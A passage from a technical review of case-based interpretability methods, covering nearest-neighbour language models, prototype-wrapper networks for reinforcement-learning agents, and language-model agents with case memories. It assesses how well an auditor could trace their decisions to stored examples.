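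Adding a datastore doesn't help much with reasoning either. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added datastores to three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Perplexity improved when the datastore matched the subject, but scores on most reasoning tests fell slightly. On school mathematics problems, Llama 2 dropped from 14.8% to 13.5% with a datastore of mathematics textbooks. One question asked for an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared in *Twin Peaks*. The search found actors from the first series but could not combine the two facts. Even when Geng and colleagues made sure that the correct answer was among the neighbours, Llama 3 answered only half of these two-step questions correctly.

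Khandelwal and colleagues expected the datastore to help most with rare facts and names. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, found the opposite for rare words, because the search usually failed to retrieve them. Retrieval helped more on grammar tests. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, tested whether models preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. On relative clauses with rare words, retrieval raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 41% to 70%, still well below its 95% with common words. Passages with the same sentence structure helped most, and passages similar only in meaning helped little.

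Nearest-neighbour models are slow and need a lot of memory. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2021) measured a 10- to 30-fold slowdown. Geng and colleagues needed 44 GB of memory for a datastore built from 2.2 GB of text, even with compression. The datastore may not need to cover all the training data, though. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), which studied retrieval more generally in models of up to three billion parameters, found that storing one token per parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain observed.

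### Faster successors, with and without the passage

*Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces NEST, which keeps the link between generated text and its source. NEST first finds relevant passages and builds a small datastore from those alone. When a match is strong enough, it copies several words at once and keeps only as many as are likely under the combined model. Copying made Llama 2 70B 1.8 times faster. Depending on the model and task, between 33% and 96% of the generated tokens came from an identifiable document.

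The spans NEST copies can be traced to a source, but when the 70B model answered questions, they averaged 4.3 tokens, often too short to contain a whole claim. NEST also improved accuracy less than putting retrieved passages in the prompt did. On a measure of how many facts in a generated biography a reference source supports, the 70B model scored 34.2 alone, 41.6 with NEST and 52.9 with retrieved passages in its prompt. But a model's answer may not draw on the passages in its prompt, so their presence doesn't show where the answer came from.

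Other successors gain speed by dropping the lookup. *Memory Decoder* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to imitate a datastore's predictions. It took 1.28 times as long as the base model, compared with 2.17 times for kNN-LM, and lowered GPT-2 small's perplexity to 13.4, compared with 15.6 for kNN-LM. *MLP Memory* (2025) follows the same idea. *The COUNT* (2026) stores how often short word sequences occur, but not the texts they came from. These changes help developers, but an auditor can no longer trace a prediction to a stored passage, which was the reason to prefer a datastore.

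### A labelled channel or a passage with a known share

ProtoT gives an auditor a label such as "dates and historical periods" and a number for how much a token used that channel. kNN-LM gives a passage and its exact contribution to the probability of a word. kNN-LM's output is much easier to check, but the size of a passage's contribution can mislead. In another example from Khandelwal and colleagues, the text describes a mushroom and stops at "In age, it". The closest passage describes a different fungus and continues with "develops". That passage supplies about 60% of the word's final probability, but it is not evidence for anything the sentence might go on to say about the first mushroom.

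The passages' share also shrinks when the ordinary model is confident. If both parts give a word a probability of 0.9, the passages account for a quarter of the total, and the rest comes from the ordinary model, with no passages to inspect. When many passages each contribute a little, the auditor may have to read up to 1,024 of them for a single token. As with image prototypes, the auditor can see that two passages are close but not why.

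A datastore makes correction simple. Deleting the Warbrick sentence would lower the probability of "development" from 0.34 towards the ordinary model's 0.09, unless other retrieved passages also raised it. But the model was also trained on that sentence, and deleting it from the datastore does not undo that training. SILO, a model described by Geng and colleagues, avoids this problem by training only on permissively licensed text and keeping other text in the datastore. Deleting a document from that datastore removes all of its influence, provided that no copy was in the training data.

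Confidential text could go into the datastore for the same reason, but Karolczak and Stefanowski's warning about displaying real records would then apply. Cao and colleagues used clinical notes on more than 46,000 patients as one of their test collections. Unlike ProtoT's channel labels, a kNN-LM built on those notes would show an auditor what doctors wrote about particular patients.

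## Agents that act from past cases

An agent chooses a series of actions, such as steering a car or searching the web, and each action changes the situation it faces next. An auditor must therefore explain a sequence of decisions, and an early mistake may cause harm much later. Researchers have built two kinds of case-based agent. One compares its current state with example states and computes its action from the similarities. The other retrieves records of earlier tasks and adds them to a language model's prompt.

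### Wrapping a trained policy

*Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) introduced the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net) for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn a high reward. In the trained network, called a policy, an encoder turns the current state $s$, such as an image of a racetrack, into a vector $z=f_{\mathrm{enc}}(s)$, and the last layer turns that vector into an action. PW-Net keeps the encoder and replaces the last layer.

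A person first picks example states for each action, such as a picture of the car turning left. For example $j$ of action $i$, a small network $h_{i,j}$ converts $z$ into a new vector $z_{i,j}$. PW-Net compares this vector with the example's prototype, using ProtoPNet's similarity function. It multiplies each similarity $s_{i,j}$ by a weight and adds up the results:

$$a'_i=\sum_j W'_{i,j}\,s_{i,j}$$

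The person also sets the weights $W'$. A right-turn example could have a weight of +1 for steering and a left-turn example −1, so that the car turns in the direction of whichever example the current state resembles more. In the illustration that accompanies the code, which is copied on Ecosyste.ms, the state is most similar to the examples of turning left and accelerating, so the car does both. Training adjusts only the small networks, until the wrapped agent imitates the original.

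The action depends only on these similarities, so the explanation is faithful at the last step. However, the similarities may not match what a person sees. Training rewards each small network for reproducing the original agent's action, so the network could place every state in which that agent brakes close to the braking example, whatever the pictures look like. *ProtoX* (2022), a post-hoc method for explaining policies, deliberately groups states into scenarios so that states that look different can share a prototype if the agent acts the same way in both. This may describe the policy well, but a viewer who expects two similar pictures could find the explanation hard to believe.

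### Reward and the choice of examples

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) compares the original agents with several wrapped versions on six simulated tasks. The table shows average rewards (higher is better), which aren't comparable between tasks. Only the PW-Nets for Car Racing and Pong used examples picked by hand.

| Task | Original agent | PW-Net | Vamshi and Yang's prototypes | Prototypes learned with the task |
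|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.6 | 220.7 | 220.9 | −10.2 |
| Pong | 12.1 | 10.7 | 15.0 | 8.6 |
| Bipedal Walker | 312.3 | 308.3 | 312.1 | 197.9 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.8 | 216.4 | 218.0 | 131.0 |
| Humanoid Standup | 74,931 | 74,980 | 75,113 | – |
| Acrobot | −85.5 | −84.7 | −83.1 | – |

PW-Net earned less than the original agent only in Pong and Bipedal Walker. The reward in Pong is the winning margin in a game to 21 points, so the wrapped agent still won comfortably. But Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco reported in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions* (2023) that PW-Net chose the same action as the original agent in Pong only 88.9% of the time. The explanation describes the wrapped agent, so an auditor has to check that the wrapped agent is the one in use.

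Learning the prototypes together with the task, as ProtoPNet does, worked badly. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (2023) also found that prototypes designed with human experience outperformed learned ones. Two later methods avoid manual selection without losing reward. Shared-PW-Net, from Borzillo and colleagues, clusters the states in which the original agent takes each action and starts training from the cluster centres. It earned 219.4 in Car Racing and 13.0 in Pong. Vamshi and Yang find prototypes in a separate stage. A small network places states with the same action close together and learns one central vector per action. The method replaces each vector with the nearest real state, then trains the wrapper with these prototypes fixed.

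A high reward doesn't show that the examples are good. PW-Net's results for Humanoid Standup and Acrobot come from prototypes that simply average each action's states. Vamshi and Yang argue that such averages are often "semantically uninformative", yet PW-Net earned as much reward with them as the original agent did. Vamshi and Yang's own method ignores direction when it groups states in the walking and standing-up tasks, so one prototype may represent moving a joint strongly either way. The states in those tasks are also lists of physical measurements, so few people could tell what a prototype is an example of.

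By 2026, an agent could also learn its prototypes from the start instead of imitating a finished policy. *This State Looks Like That* presents ProtoSAC, which gives each prototype a range of likely actions and blends them by how similar the current state is to each prototype. ProtoSAC performed as well as the standard version of the same training method on eight control tasks.

### Predicting when the car will fail

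In their user study, Kenny and colleagues found that PW-Net helped people match their trust to the agent's reliability and do the task better than standard explanations or a black box did. Vamshi and Yang ran a similar test with Car Racing. Twenty-five people saw the prototypes, and another 25 read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations. Each participant saw 20 scenes and rated how safely the car would drive. The agent drove safely in the ten scenes with ordinary track and failed in the ten with new types of road and red obstacles.

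The two groups rated the ordinary scenes similarly. In the unfamiliar ones, people who had seen prototypes were better at predicting failure, while the others tended to overestimate safety. This result is more useful than most results for bird classifiers because it concerns errors. But every unfamiliar scene was unsafe, so participants could do well just by distrusting anything that looked different from the examples. The text about millions of simulations may also have made the group that hadn't seen prototypes more confident. Including unfamiliar but safe scenes would have shown whether the prototypes helped people understand the agent or only made them cautious.

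PW-Net's lead author has since moved from examples to labelled concepts. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues introduced CW-Net in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) and published it in *Nature* in September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they trained it on 130 million labelled driving scenes to recognise concepts such as "close to cyclist". The last part of the car's planning system must use these concepts to choose a path.

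Researchers tested CW-Net in a robotaxi on a private track. The car kept stopping for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed it had detected the cyclist. CW-Net's concepts showed that it had not. The car had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and a separate emergency brake had stopped it. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that people also predicted the car's behaviour better in online studies, one with nine experts and 30 other people and another with 99 participants. It is not yet known whether this prevents crashes. A concept is quicker to read than a picture of an earlier scene, but it doesn't lead an auditor to any particular training record.

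### Language models with a case memory

*DS-Agent* (Guo, Deng et al., 2024) applies the full cycle of retrieve, reuse, revise and retain to a language model that builds machine-learning models. Its first cases came from winning teams' reports and highly ranked code on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Given a new task, DS-Agent retrieves the cases whose text is most similar to the task description. The language model adapts the best one into a plan, and the system writes and runs the code. The model then uses the results to rerank the retrieved cases and revise the plan. If the new solution does better, DS-Agent stores the task and the code as a case.

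In a cheaper mode, DS-Agent retrieves the single most similar solved task and adapts its code in one attempt. On 18 new tasks, it produced working code 99% of the time with GPT-4 and 85% with GPT-3.5, compared with 60% and 56% for the best competing agents. Those agents also differ from DS-Agent in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to its memory of solved tasks alone.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, built a research agent that answers questions with web searches and other tools. One language model plans the work and another carries it out. A case consists of a task, the plan for it and whether the plan succeeded, so Memento also remembers failures. The planner's prompt contains the $K$ cases most similar to the new task. If $s$ is the task, $M$ the memory and $a$ the plan, the whole procedure is

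$$\pi(a\mid s,M)=\sum_{c\in M}\mu(c\mid s,M)\;p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(a\mid s,c)$$

The first factor, $\mu$, is the probability of retrieving case $c$. The second is the probability that the language model writes plan $a$ after reading that case. Writing the plan combines reuse and revision in one step. When the task ends, Memento retains the result.

Memento scored 79.4% on the test set of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need several steps and tools. Zhou and colleagues also ran it with the memory switched off, and found that the memory added between 4.7 and 9.6 percentage points on tasks unlike those it had stored. This is better evidence for the value of cases than the DS-Agent comparison, because the rest of the system stayed the same. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both systems, and cases may help a stronger model less.

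The formula also shows why Memento is harder to audit than PW-Net. In PW-Net, similarity to an example determines the action through a sum that anyone can check, but in Memento it determines only $\mu$, the choice of text for the prompt. A language model then writes the plan, and it may follow the case, misread it or ignore it. A log of the prompt records which cases the model received, but not how they affected the plan. Even kNN-LM gives each retrieved passage a known share of a word's probability, but Memento has no equivalent measure for its cases.

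In a second version of Memento, a small network uses earlier results to estimate the probability that each case will lead to success, and the agent retrieves the cases with the highest estimates. Similarity doesn't determine the choice, so an auditor can't treat a case's retrieval as evidence that it resembles the new task.

### Swapping the retrieved case

Researchers can test whether an agent uses a case by changing the case and running the agent again. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* with four agent systems, 13 language models and nine sets of tasks. They tested both raw experience, the full record of an earlier run, and condensed experience, a short lesson drawn from such records. They emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They also corrupted the lessons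 or replaced them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols.

On most tasks, agents succeeded much less often when Zhao and colleagues removed the raw records or replaced them with unrelated ones. Changing the lessons usually made little difference. The pattern also held for newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Larger versions of the same open model did not use the lessons more faithfully.

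The most important result for an audit comes from ReasoningBank, an agent that stores only lessons. Its success on web tasks fell when Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons, but hardly changed when they replaced them with irrelevant text or symbols. The agent seemed to benefit from having a block of text, whatever it contained. Comparing results with the memory on and off, as in the Memento test, therefore can't show that an agent uses the content of its cases. Zhao and colleagues did not test Memento, whose stored plans are more specific than general advice but much less detailed than a full record.

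On some tasks, even the raw records had no clear effect. On one test that requires combining facts, an agent called ExpeL answered 62 of 100 questions correctly with the real records and between 63 and 65 with altered ones. On another such test, it answered 48 correctly with the real records and between 43 and 47 with altered ones. Differences this small could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model already knew enough to answer without help. A log of these runs would still show retrieved cases beside every answer, even though the cases may not have influenced it.

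Swapping a case can also affect an agent without changing its success rate. The agent might take a different route to the same result, or do better on some tasks and worse on others. Zhao and colleagues examined web tasks that the agent completed without lessons but failed with them. With one model, Qwen3-32B, they attributed 79% of these failures on shopping sites to lessons that distracted the agent from its goal. In other failures, the agent followed an outdated pattern without checking the page, or assumed that something must be there and stopped early. Some of these failures may have been bad luck, but they suggest that a lesson can influence an agent even when its average score doesn't change. An auditor should compare the actions in each run as well as the scores.

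*Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a procedure that would suit this purpose. It replaces one step in an agent's reasoning with a step that contradicts it, then lets the agent continue. An auditor could do the same with a retrieved case. Each test would need several runs because a language model's output varies. Testing four cases separately with ten runs each, plus ten unchanged runs for comparison, would take 50 runs to explain a single decision. If the agent sends emails or spends money, all of these runs would have to take place in a simulation. Smaller models would make this more affordable. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) adds a case memory to an agent with a small language model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

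Anyone with access to such an agent's memory can delete a bad case, but the agent may already have used that case to write other plans and stored those as new cases. To remove its influence, an auditor would need a record of which cases were in the prompt when the agent produced each entry. With PW-Net, by contrast, a person can change an example or a weight and calculate the effect on any stored state.

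### How much there is to read, and in what units

An agent built on the largest PRISM model, which activates up to 32 prototypes per token, would produce up to 64,000 activations in a run of 2,000 tokens, compared with ten prototypes for one bird. Reading them at five seconds each would take up to 89 hours. Control agents have the same problem. If a car with four prototypes made ten decisions a second, it would produce 2,400 similarity scores a minute, although most would barely differ from the ones before.

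Comparing units larger than tokens is a better solution than having an auditor read only the actions that matter. If the agent deletes some files with a command of 15 tokens, the auditor would have at most 480 activations to read, but the reason for the deletion may be in something the agent wrote much earlier.

PW-Net applies cases to single steps, which works when the current state contains everything relevant. A picture of a bend is enough to judge whether to steer, but whether an agent should delete a file may depend on an instruction from 20 steps before. Memento applies cases to plans. If it retrieved four cases in each of five rounds of planning, an auditor would have only 20 to read. However, the model that carries out the plan does so without cases, and a sensible plan can include a harmful step. Memento also stores only the final step of each run, so the auditor can't look up how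 an earlier plan unfolded. ExpeL retrieves raw records of whole episodes. These include the details, but two episodes can be alike overall and differ in the one action that caused harm.

Work on robots suggests a unit larger than a single step but smaller than a whole plan. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, studied models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. They picked out key moments in the movement of the robot's arm and grouped them into events by appearance, position and timing. In one of the models, changing the internal features they found using these events had the strongest effect on behaviour. *StellaVLA* (2026) retrieves demonstrations that its developers have divided into subgoals, each with a description, a key image and the robot's movements in words. An auditor could compare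 two subgoals in a few seconds and still see what the robot did. Similarity to an event does not determine the action in either system, so for now these units make the record easier to read but not more faithful.

### When no past case fits

A case-based agent needs a way to recognise that nothing in its experience resembles the current situation. PW-Net's similarity scores can show this, because they fall towards zero as a state moves away from every prototype. At a squared distance of 100, the similarity is only 0.01. But PW-Net doesn't act more cautiously when its scores are low. If the controls are continuous, all the outputs shrink together, and the car neither steers nor brakes. If the agent has to pick one action from a list, it takes the one with the highest score, even if the top two scores are 0.01 and 0.009. A developer could set a minimum score below which the agent stops or hands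 over to a person. This would catch only the situations that the encoder places far from the prototypes, and some medical PIP-Nets failed to place even photographs of birds far from theirs.

ProtoSAC averages its prototypes' actions, weighted by similarity. The weights always add up to one, so the agent acts just as decisively when every prototype is a poor match. DS-Agent's cheaper mode always retrieves the most similar solved task, even if it is a poor match, and Memento always retrieves its top $K$. The failures with outdated patterns suggest that a poor match can do harm. DS-Agent and Memento both calculate the similarity of each case, so logging it would at least let an auditor see when a match was weak. They could also refuse to retrieve cases below a similarity threshold. But when no case met the threshold, the language model would act on its training alone, and the auditor would have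 no case to inspect in exactly the situations that were new to the agent.
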